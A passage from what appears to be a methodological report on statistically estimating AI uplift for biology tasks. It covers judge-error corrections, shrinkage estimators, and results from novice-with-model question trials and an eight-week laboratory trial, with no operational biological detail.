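The one half comes from counting the judge's mistakes. Suppose the model fails on a fraction f of items and the judge mismarks at least that many. The judge's mistakes are missed failures and false alarms, and the model's failures are either missed or caught. There must therefore be at least as many false alarms as caught failures, so at most half of the judge's "fail" marks are right. If r is the fraction that are right, and the correlation is positive, ρ² is at most (r − f)/(1 − f), which is less than one half because r is at most one half.

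The argument also works with success and failure exchanged, which matters more for dangerous capabilities because success is usually the rarer result. If 15 percent of attempts succeed, a judge that mismarks 15 percent of transcripts cannot double the value of the expert marks. If 2 percent succeed, the judge must mismark fewer than 2 percent to have any chance of doubling it. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model does can at most quadruple the value, and one that makes a third as many can at most multiply it by six. The judge in the example makes a third as many mistakes as there are successes, and with unlimited marks it multiplies the value by 3.4.

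A judge can agree with experts most of the time and still be useless. Suppose 5 percent of attempts succeed and a judge passes 5 percent of transcripts at random. It has no bias and agrees with the experts about 90 percent of the time, but its marks carry no information about which attempts succeeded. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be this uninformative at any agreement rate of at least 50 percent but below 100. Developers who report only an agreement rate therefore haven't shown that their judge saves any expert time.

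They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which people compare chatbots' answers. On MMLU, the value of a correct label stayed below two, often far below, for nearly every combination of judge and model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers raised the value, which then slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 percent less accurate than the judge.

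These models date from 2023 and 2024. Current judges are much better, but so are the models they judge, and the limit depends only on how the two compare. The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than the task. For example, a program can check whether an attack on a computer network reached its target, even if it could never have planned the attack. Judging a written plan for growing a virus, however, may take nearly as much expertise as writing one.

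### Correcting for false passes and false failures

The simple correction treats the judge's bias as one number. Another approach separates its two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the fraction of true successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the fraction of true failures that it fails. If the true rate is p, the judge's long-run pass rate is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

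In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overstates true rates below 0.75 and understates those above it. A true rate of 0.15 would appear as 0.39, because most cases are failures and the judge labels 30 percent of failures as successes.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

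p = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that experts have marked. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 expert marks, Lee and colleagues' 95 percent intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values of p.

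The experts could instead have used those 200 marks to estimate p directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more accurate. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the numbers of judge and expert marks are large, the corrected judge has the lower variance when

p(1 − p) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

The left side is at most a quarter, so q must be above about 0.854 for any rate to satisfy the inequality. The table shows the range of true rates that satisfy it for several values of q. Its last two columns give the errors of the corrected judge and the tuned prediction-powered estimate when p is 0.15, as percentages of the human-only error.

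| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge beats experts alone | Corrected judge at p = 0.15 | Tuned estimate at p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | None | 204% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 110% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 46% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 8% | 7% |

When successes are rare, the judge must be extremely accurate. In 2026, Lee and colleagues measured several judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to improve on human-only scoring, though stronger judges came closer.

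The tuned estimate does better in every row because it uses the expert marks both to measure the judge's errors and to estimate the success rate directly. Rogan and Gladen's formula uses them only to measure the judge's errors. Under the table's assumptions, the tuned estimate is exactly as accurate as the best weighted average of the corrected judge and the human-only rate. A judge that fails Lee and colleagues' test can therefore still save expert time.

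### When the labels come from an earlier model

The older formula, however, remains valid when the expert-marked transcripts have a different success rate from the new ones, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A developer might need this to reuse expert marks from an earlier model.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Experts labeled transcripts from an old model that succeeded 15 percent of the time, and the new model succeeds 40 percent of the time. The judge passes 42 percent of the new transcripts, which Rogan and Gladen's formula correctly adjusts to 40 percent. Both prediction-powered corrections understate the increase in capability. The simple version subtracts the judge's 7-point bias on the old transcripts and gives 35 percent. The tuned version gives only about 27 percent because it also relies on the old success rate.

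Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the misclassification formula stayed unbiased as the success rate in the labelled data changed. But the judge's error rates may also change with a new model. If the new model's wrong answers are more fluent and plausible than the old model's, the judge will pass more of them, and specificity will fall. The formula would then count the extra false passes as real successes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as long and short answers, which helps only if the groups capture what has changed.

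*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses a wider version of this problem, in which both the human raters and the outputs differ from those in actual use. The method combines a model that predicts human ratings with weights that make the sample resemble the target population. The estimate is valid if either part is good enough. For a new dangerous capability, a developer may have little evidence that either is, so a small fresh sample of expert ratings would be safer.

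### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

All the corrections so far aim to be unbiased. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias to reduce variance. They use a few expert labels and many judge labels to estimate how often a model fails, for example by giving an unsafe reply. Their method looks for the combination of failure rate, true-positive rate (the fraction of failures the judge flags) and false-positive rate (the fraction of acceptable outputs it flags) that makes all the observed labels most probable.

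Without further restrictions, this maximum-likelihood method is about as accurate as the tuned prediction-powered estimate in large samples. Shen and colleagues restrict the judge's two error rates to 75 percent credible intervals calculated from the expert labels, which stops the method from fitting the data with an implausibly good or bad judge. In the example of 40 transcripts, the judge wrongly passed two of 34 failed attempts, so their rule would limit the estimated false-positive rate (the share of failed attempts the judge passes) to between about 4 and 14 percent.

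The method was tested on two public data sets with fairly small models. On Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, the task was to estimate the error rate of a classifier that used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. On SafeRLHF, the task was to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with prediction-powered and similar methods. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by up to 23 percent on Jigsaw and slightly more than 30 percent on SafeRLHF. The reductions were largest with the fewest expert labels.

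Knowing the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates exactly would help far more. With 40 expert labels, 2,000 judge labels, a true rate of 0.15, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the unrestricted method's error is 53 percent of the human-only error under Shen and colleagues' formulas. It falls to 4 percent if the analyst fixes both of the judge's rates at their true values. Credible intervals for those rates from 40 labels are too wide to capture much of this gain.

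Setting the rates to wrong values biases the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. When the event is rare, an error in the false-positive rate causes most of the bias, because most outputs are negatives. In the same example, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.15 instead of 0.10 lowers the estimated success rate from 0.15 to about 0.10, because the method counts some real successes as judge errors. An equal error in the true-positive rate changes the estimate by less than one percentage point.

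The restriction still lowers mean squared error if the squared bias it adds is smaller than the variance it removes. With 40 expert labels, this holds when the error in the false-positive rate is less than about 4 points. If the error is 2 points, the restricted method is better than the unrestricted one until the study has about 150 expert labels and proportionally more judge labels.

These results apply to fixed values, so they do not cover Shen and colleagues' intervals, which adjust to the data and narrow as labels accumulate. That should limit the harm, but the intervals and the final estimate use the same expert labels, so an unlucky sample affects both. For a safety decision, the dangerous case is an interval that lies entirely above the judge's true false-positive rate, because it pushes the capability estimate down.

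### Correcting each task and then shrinking

When there are many tasks, a developer can combine this kind of correction with the shrinkage that Green and Strawderman applied to unpaired results. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses the automated scores twice, first to reduce noise in each task's human result and then as a target for shrinkage.

The method has three steps:

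- The judge scores every item in every task, including those with human labels.
- For each task separately, the analyst calculates the tuned prediction-powered estimate and its variance, v_i. This estimate is unbiased but still noisy, because each task has few human labels.
- The analyst moves each estimate part of the way toward the judge's average on that task's unlabelled items. The weight on the judge's average is v_i/(v_i + ω), so noisier estimates move further. One number, ω (omega), sets the overall amount of shrinkage for all the tasks.

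The judge's average has almost no sampling noise, so the usual case for shrinkage applies to the noise left after the second step. This holds even though shrinkage moves the estimate back toward the biased average after the judge's bias has been removed. The number ω has the same role as τ² in Fay and Herriot's model.

Li and Ignatiadis choose ω by minimising an estimate of the total loss. For a task with weight w on the judge's average, the estimated loss is

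(1 − 2w)v + 2wk + w²(gap)²

where the gap is the distance between the corrected estimate and the judge's average. Apart from the middle term, this is the unbiased risk estimate that Rosenman and colleagues used for unpaired studies. The extra quantity k is the covariance between the corrected estimate and its target, which is not zero because both depend on the judge's marks for the unlabelled items. The formula uses only means, variances and covariances, so it does not require normal errors.

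As the number of tasks grows, the method's average error becomes no higher than that of either the tuned estimates or the judge's averages. This guarantee is weaker in one respect than Green and Strawderman's, which holds for as few as three tasks.

Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on Amazon food reviews and galaxy photographs. They used the language model BERT, with and without extra training on reviews of other products, to estimate the average star rating of each of the 200 most-reviewed products from the review text. They used an image classifier to estimate the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms in each of 100 groups. In both cases they kept the true labels for a random 20 percent of items, hid the rest and repeated the split 200 times. The table, from the final version of their paper, gives mean squared error as a percentage of the error from using only the labelled items.

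| Method | Reviews, basic BERT | Reviews, trained BERT | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated average alone | 170% | 16% | 347% |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 44% | 26% | 49% |
| Shrinkage without correction | 66% | 16% | 73% |
| Correction, then shrinkage to the group mean | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| Correction, then shrinkage to the automated average | 35% | 14% | 43% |

The full method had the lowest error each time. When the automated scores were poor, the correction produced most of the improvement and shrinkage added a little. Shrinkage helped more when the scores were good, nearly halving the error that remained after the correction. Shrinkage alone was less reliable. In a simulation with a badly flawed predictor, it raised the error to 121 percent of the label-only figure, while the full method reduced it to 79 percent.

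Each product had between about 40 and 180 labels, which is similar to what a dangerous-capability evaluation might have for each task. But there were 200 products, and few such evaluations cover that many comparable tasks. The full method gave a better estimate than the labels alone for 71 percent of products with basic BERT, 81 percent with trained BERT and 67 percent of galaxy groups, so roughly a fifth to a third of the individual estimates got worse.

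### Marking transcripts and measuring people

A corrected judge estimates the success rate that experts would report if they marked every transcript. Its accuracy depends on having many unmarked transcripts of the same kind, which human trials rarely have. If novices make 40 attempts, experts can usually mark all 40, leaving none for the judge to score. Chaganty and colleagues showed that the best unbiased estimate is then the average of the experts' marks. Attempts are the scarce resource in such a trial. The judge helps more when participants produce hundreds of written answers and expert marking is the main expense.

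Expert labels can also be wrong. Kim warns that high agreement does not show that a judge and a human are rating the same quality. An expert and a judge might both pass a protocol that reads well but would fail in a laboratory, and correcting the judge against that expert's labels would not remove the error they share.

The thousands of transcripts that developers have usually come from the model working alone. Expert marks on a sample of them correct the bias that comes from the judge, but the result is still an unpaired proxy for what novices achieve. Suppose the judge passes 25 percent of the model's own attempts, experts would pass 20 percent, and novices using the model succeed 15 percent of the time. Expert marks on 400 of the 2,000 model transcripts can remove most of the judge's 5-point error. For a human trial with 40 attempts, the best weight on the automated result then rises from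 0.24 to about 0.54, and the lowest achievable error falls from 76 to about 46 percent of the human-only figure. More marks from the judge would not reduce the other 5 points of bias, which come from the difference between what the model does alone and what novices do with it.

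## Eight biology test sets: novices with a model against the model alone

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio published a study in which they gave the same sets of biology questions to novices with models, novices without them, and models working alone. The models' own scores are a cheap proxy for the assisted novices' scores. Four of the eight test sets have published figures for both, which is enough to try Green and Strawderman's rule on real data but not to show whether it helped.

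### The trial and its scores

The study had two groups of novices. The first was ten people without science backgrounds, who had degrees in subjects such as English and film. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The second was 47 people who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Most of them did a single coding or design task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

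Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had only the internet, with AI search summaries turned off. The time limit was 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and 13 hours for the longest exercise.

The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test cover practical problems in working with viruses and other pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory technique. In all three, people must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely works. LAB-Bench tests a range of research skills, World Class Biology asks for short written answers, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions. ABC-Bench has three coding tasks, and Long-Form Virology is a design exercise in several parts.

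Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but an odds ratio overstates the ratio of success rates. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, about three and a half times as high.

The table shows mean scores. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure, and World Class Biology is left out for the same reason. The last column is the model's standalone score minus the assisted novices' score.

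| Test set | Internet only | Novices with models | Model alone | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.310 | −0.002 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 | +0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.633 | – | +0.211 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.107 | – | −0.171 |
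| ABC-Bench, one task | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – | – |

Novices with models scored about 5.4 times as high as novices without them on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 4.0 times as high on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The largest difference in points was on one ABC-Bench task, but only about 15 people attempted it. The two groups' scores on that task are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six succeeding without.

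Novices with a model beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices had more time as well as more help.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made no significant difference there because both groups were given the main research paper the exercise depends on. Participants had to interpret a paper instead of finding one, which left less for a model to add. The researchers also accidentally left a required instruction out of one part of the participants' version, and they graded people on seven criteria in that part and models on ten. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal. The assisted novices beat the average model on this exercise, but the comparison is weak evidence of what either could do.

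All these scores come from work at a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, distinguishes the knowledge and planning these tests measure from the physical skills that the larger laboratory trial tested.

### Why models alone often scored higher

Where novices with a model did worse than the model alone, even though they could have copied its answers, they may have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones because they couldn't judge which were right. About 80 percent of participants with models asked for direct answers at some point, but 83 percent also tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. When participants with models reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring more to the models went with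 better scores.

Safeguards probably explain little of the gap on the question sets, because about 90 percent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The gap also depends on whether the standalone score is the best model's or the average over models. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says in its summary that the best standalone model often outperformed assisted novices, though a novice doesn't know in advance which model will be best on a given test. On the four test sets with expert scores, assisted novices averaged 27 percent and did better than the average standalone model. The table mixes the two measures. Its standalone figures for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam are averages over models, while those for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench are apparently the best model's scores. This may explain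 part of the difference between the positive and negative gaps.

On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices beat even the best model, which scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured questions. A simpler possible explanation is that some novices found answers online. The questions are public, and the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early because some participants had found them online. Only 18 questions remained, with one assisted answer each, so finding two answers would have added about 0.11 to the novices' score.

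### Green and Strawderman's rule on four test sets

The following illustrative calculation uses figures published by Zhang and colleagues, who did not combine the two kinds of score themselves. It treats the assisted novices' scores as the human-only estimates and the standalone scores as the shrinkage targets.

1. **Count the answers.** Two participants per condition apparently answered each question in three of the sets, and one did so in Humanity's Last Exam. That gives 80 assisted answers for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 80 for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 56 for LAB-Bench and 18 for Humanity's Last Exam. The reported scores of 0.413 and 0.278 match 33 correct out of 80 and 5 out of 18. The other two scores fit less exactly, so their counts may be slightly off.
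2. **Calculate the variances.** If the answers are independent, p(1 − p)/n gives 0.0030, 0.0024, 0.0044 and 0.0112, in the same order. Green and Strawderman's rule needs a single variance, so the calculation uses the average, 0.0052.
3. **Add the squared gaps.** They are 0.000, 0.057, 0.045 and 0.029, for a total of 0.131.
4. **Calculate the weight.** With four test sets, K − 2 is 2, and 2 × 0.0052/0.131 is 0.08.

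Every human score therefore moves 8 percent of the way to the standalone score. The fifth column of the table shows the results. The last column uses a separate weight for each test set, as Fay and Herriot did for small towns, so noisier scores move further.

| Test set | Novices with models | Standard error | Model alone | Common weight of 0.08 | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities | 0.413 | 0.055 | 0.411 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
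| Molecular Biology Capabilities | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.492 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.066 | 0.633 | 0.439 | 0.450 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.264 | 0.229 |

With the common weight, no score moves by more than two percentage points, well within its standard error. By Stein's risk formula, total error falls by only about 4 percent. The rule rightly gives the proxy almost no weight, because the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The gap is almost five standard errors on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and more than three on LAB-Bench.

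Other reasonable choices give similar weights. Using the best model's score for Humanity's Last Exam instead of the average raises the weight to 0.10. The arcsine scale that Efron and Morris used for batting averages gives 0.08 again. The Virology Capabilities Test can serve as a fifth set if the standalone score comes from elsewhere. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test's text-only questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the experts' score on those questions as 21.1 percent, so o3 scored about 42 percent. Including this set gives a weight of 0.09.

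The separate weights are harder to defend because they depend on the typical size of the proxy's bias, which is estimated from only the four gaps. The estimate is about 17 points, a variance of 0.028 with a standard error of 0.023. With this very rough figure, the method gives the proxy a weight of 0.28 on Humanity's Last Exam and lowers the novices' score there by five points. If that score could delay a release, four gaps would be weak evidence for lowering it.

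### Ten people and many answers

The calculation breaks several of the conditions behind the guarantee. Most obviously, the variances are unequal, with the variance for Humanity's Last Exam almost five times that for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Humanity's Last Exam contributes 53 percent of the total variance, while the condition that Rosenman and colleagues proved for their common weight allows no result to contribute more than a quarter. The weight of 0.08 is about half of theirs, but even a smaller weight of this form loses its guarantee for ordinary total loss once one result contributes more than half the variance. Leaving out Humanity's Last Exam would leave too few results to meet their condition, which requires at least four.

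The 2005 version of the rule, which allows for unequal variances, gives a weight of 0.05 here. However, its guarantee applies to precision-weighted loss, in which errors on Humanity's Last Exam count least.

A bigger problem is that the same ten people produced all 234 answers. Suppose each person gave eight of the 80 answers on a test, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because some people use models better than others. The variance of the test score is then 1.7 times what the simple formula gives. Correcting all four variances this way raises the weight from 0.08 to about 0.11, because the human scores are less reliable than they looked.

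Using the same people for every test also weakens the guarantee. If a person's advantage is the same across tests, the errors on the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests have a correlation of about 0.47. For four equally noisy test sets, the risk calculation guarantees an improvement at the K − 2 weight only up to a correlation of one sixth. Reducing the correlation requires more people. Asking the same ten people more questions would strengthen it, because luck with individual questions would average out but differences between people would not.

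Scores also have to lie between 0 and 1, so their errors are only roughly normal. For 5 correct answers out of 18, an exact 95 percent interval runs from 0.10 to 0.53, which extends further above the estimate than below it. The estimated variance also depends on the score. If none of the 18 answers had been correct, the formula would have given a variance of zero and treated the least reliable result as certain. The arcsine scale avoids this problem, but with 18 answers it doesn't make the errors normal.

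The full Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and the novices attempted 40 of them. If the models answered all 200, part of the gap may also reflect how hard those 40 were compared with the full test. If the models answered the same 40, an easy selection would have raised both scores, so the errors in the two scores as estimates of performance on the whole test would not be independent. The researchers should be able to remove much of this uncertainty by comparing results question by question, using data they already have.

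### Removing the average gap first

Subtracting the average gap before shrinking works best when the gaps are similar. Here the average is +7 percentage points, but the gaps range from −17 to +24, with a standard deviation of 19. The average accounts for only about 15 percent of the sum of the squared gaps.

Subtracting 7 points from each standalone score improves the match for the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench but worsens it for the other two. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the gap grows from almost zero to 7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the target falls to 0.04, and a slightly lower standalone score would have made it negative, which is impossible for a success rate. The total squared gap falls only from 0.131 to 0.112. The multiplier also drops from K − 2 to K − 3, or from 2 to 1. The weight falls to 0.05, and the expected reduction in total error falls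 from about 4 percent to 1 percent.

With ten or twenty test sets, losing one degree of freedom would hardly matter, and an average gap of 7 points might be worth removing. With four, the loss outweighs the benefit. A developer could instead remove a separate average for each type of question or each way of choosing the model, but four test sets are too few to estimate even two such averages and the weight as well.

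The spread of the gaps also limits how well a standalone score can predict assisted novices' results on a test that no novice has taken. If new test sets resemble these four, predicting the assisted novices' true rate by subtracting 7 points from the model's score would typically miss by about 20 points. An estimate from about five independent answers by assisted novices would be as accurate.

Newer models add another source of error. Reflection AI reported in November 2026 that 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all above the 41.1 percent average in the February study. These scores don't show how much novices would improve with the newer models. If novices still deferred to the models only part of the time, the gap would grow, and a correction based on the 2025 models that novices used would overstate their new score. If they had learned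 to trust the models more, the gap might stay close to zero.

### What a split-sample test would need

The four pairs of scores can't show whether shrinkage brought the estimates closer to the true rates, because nobody knows those rates. Comparing the estimates with the novices' scores doesn't help, since the unshrunk estimates are those same scores and would appear perfect.

Testing the estimates requires human results that were not used to make them. Efron and Morris used the rest of the baseball season, and Fay used a later census. In a trial like this one, researchers could randomly divide the participants into two groups. They would calculate the first group's scores, shrink them toward the model's standalone scores, and check whether the raw or the shrunken scores were closer to the second group's. As with the batting averages, noise in the second group would affect both methods equally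 on average.

The split has to keep all of a person's answers in the same group. If one person's answers appeared in both groups, that person's ability would raise or lower both groups' scores together. The raw scores would then be closer to the second group's scores than to the truth, which would bias the test against shrinkage.

Ten participants are far too few to show which method is better. Even a second trial as large as the first could easily favour the worse method, because chance errors in its scores would typically shift the comparison by about five times the expected improvement.

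A more useful test would recruit perhaps 200 novices with models, draw ten at random as the small trial, and treat the scores of the other 190 as close to the truth. The researchers could repeat the draw a thousand times, as statisticians did with samples from the Women's Health Initiative. They would need to choose the models, questions and shrinkage rules before seeing any human scores. The repeated draws would show how often each rule improves the estimate on each test set and overall, though only for those tests and models.

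The cost would not be prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for the non-coding work. At that rate, if 200 people each answered as many questions as the original ten did on these four test sets, and used all the time allowed, their pay would total about $220,000, roughly an eighth of what the large laboratory trial cost.

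## A laboratory trial whose result the benchmarks did not foretell

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study answered questions at a computer, whereas in the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory, about half of them with the help of AI models. Hong and colleagues report that 5.2 percent of the people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. Yet models from the same period outscored specialists on written virology tests, so those scores would have been a very biased proxy for the trial's results.

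### Eight weeks in the laboratory

About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with safety classifiers turned off.

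Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no written methods, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) made up the core sequence, and the preregistered main outcome was completing all three.

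| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

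The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. For the core sequence, it is based on only four people who succeeded with models and five who succeeded without them. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The cell culture results are the best evidence that models helped. The success rate was 68.8 percent in the model group and 55.3 percent in the control group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 62 percent, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for their number, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one.

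They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

### Test scores and forecasts

According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site had chosen its models partly for such scores. But a benchmark score is not a prediction of how many novices will finish a laboratory sequence, so it can be hard to tell how far the scores misled anyone.

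Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for that prediction directly, before the results were available, in a Forecasting Research Institute survey (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts for the core sequence and the rates Active Site assumed when it chose the trial's size.

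| Source | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do unaided and how much models would help them. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant.

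The low success rates also made the trial less informative. It needed about 75 people per group to detect the effect Active Site had assumed. At the internet group's actual success rate, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as most forecasters expected, but weak evidence that models made no difference.

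Even so, the trial's result led 26 of 65 respondents in a follow-up survey to lower their forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 kept theirs and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It would be 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. An evaluator who let a benchmark pull the model group's estimated success rate from 5 to 25 percent could therefore cause alarm.

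### A bias large enough to ignore

The plug-in weight prevents this by estimating the squared bias from the gap between the two results. With four successes among 77 people, V_h is about 0.00064, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The table applies the rule to several proxy values, assuming the proxy has no sampling noise. The value 0.42 is roughly o3's score on the text-only virology questions, and 0.63 is the standalone LAB-Bench score from the previous section.

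| Proxy value | Weight on the proxy | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22% | 6.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.42 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.63 | 0.2% | 5.3% |

Any value above 0.25 gets a weight below 2 percent, and higher values move the estimate even less. Precision weighting with 2,000 automated runs at 0.42 would instead put the success rate at about 36 percent.

The plug-in rule raises the expected squared error by about 5 percent if the proxy's true bias is 20 points, and by a little over 1 percent if the bias is 37 points, so the developer might as well report the human result alone. The forecasts would have been little better as proxies. The overall median of 27 percent gets a weight of 1.3 percent, and the superforecasters' 16 percent gets a weight of 5 percent.

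This protection depends on a large trial and a low success rate, which together make the standard error small. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had neither a large sample nor a low success rate. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four had succeeded with o1 and either two or three without it (the paper gives inconsistent figures).

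Even if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt advantage at least this large about one time in four. The three-in-five result has a standard error of 22 points, so shrinkage would give a proxy value of 0.25 a weight of 28 percent and lower the estimate from 60 to 50 percent. The same proxy would get almost no weight in the larger trial. The pilot's data could not show whether the lower estimate was more accurate.

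Its first-attempt rates also need careful reading because experts briefly helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and the samples are too small. They recommend collecting detailed observations at each stage instead, and dividing a procedure into independent segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Each participant would then also provide several results for a statistician to pool.

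### Partial pooling within the trial

Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model to borrow information across the trial's own tasks and participants, not from benchmarks. Such a model treats the effects in different tasks as related but not identical, and estimates both their average and how much they vary.

An analyst could estimate the effect of AI assistance separately for each of the five tasks, but the estimates would be noisy. Assuming that the effect is the same in every task gives a single, more precise estimate, though it may be wrong for all of them. Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks each task's estimate, as Fay and Herriot did with their income estimates, but toward the average across the trial's own tasks.

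In outline, the model is

log-odds of success = task difficulty + participant's skill + (average effect + task's own deviation) × M

where M is 1 for people with models and 0 for the others. The log-odds is the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Task deviations have variance τ², and participants' skills have a variance of their own. The analyst gives all these quantities prior distributions, here fairly loose ones, and the data narrow them.

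The following simplified calculation starts from each task's odds ratio, treats the tasks as independent and sets τ to 0.3, so the effect in a typical task differs from the average by a factor of about 1.35. The weight on the average is then V/(V + τ²), where V is the sampling variance of the task's log odds ratio.

| Task | Odds ratio by itself | Weight on the average | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
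| Micropipetting | 1.30 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 0.56 | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 0.70 | 1.46 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.44 |

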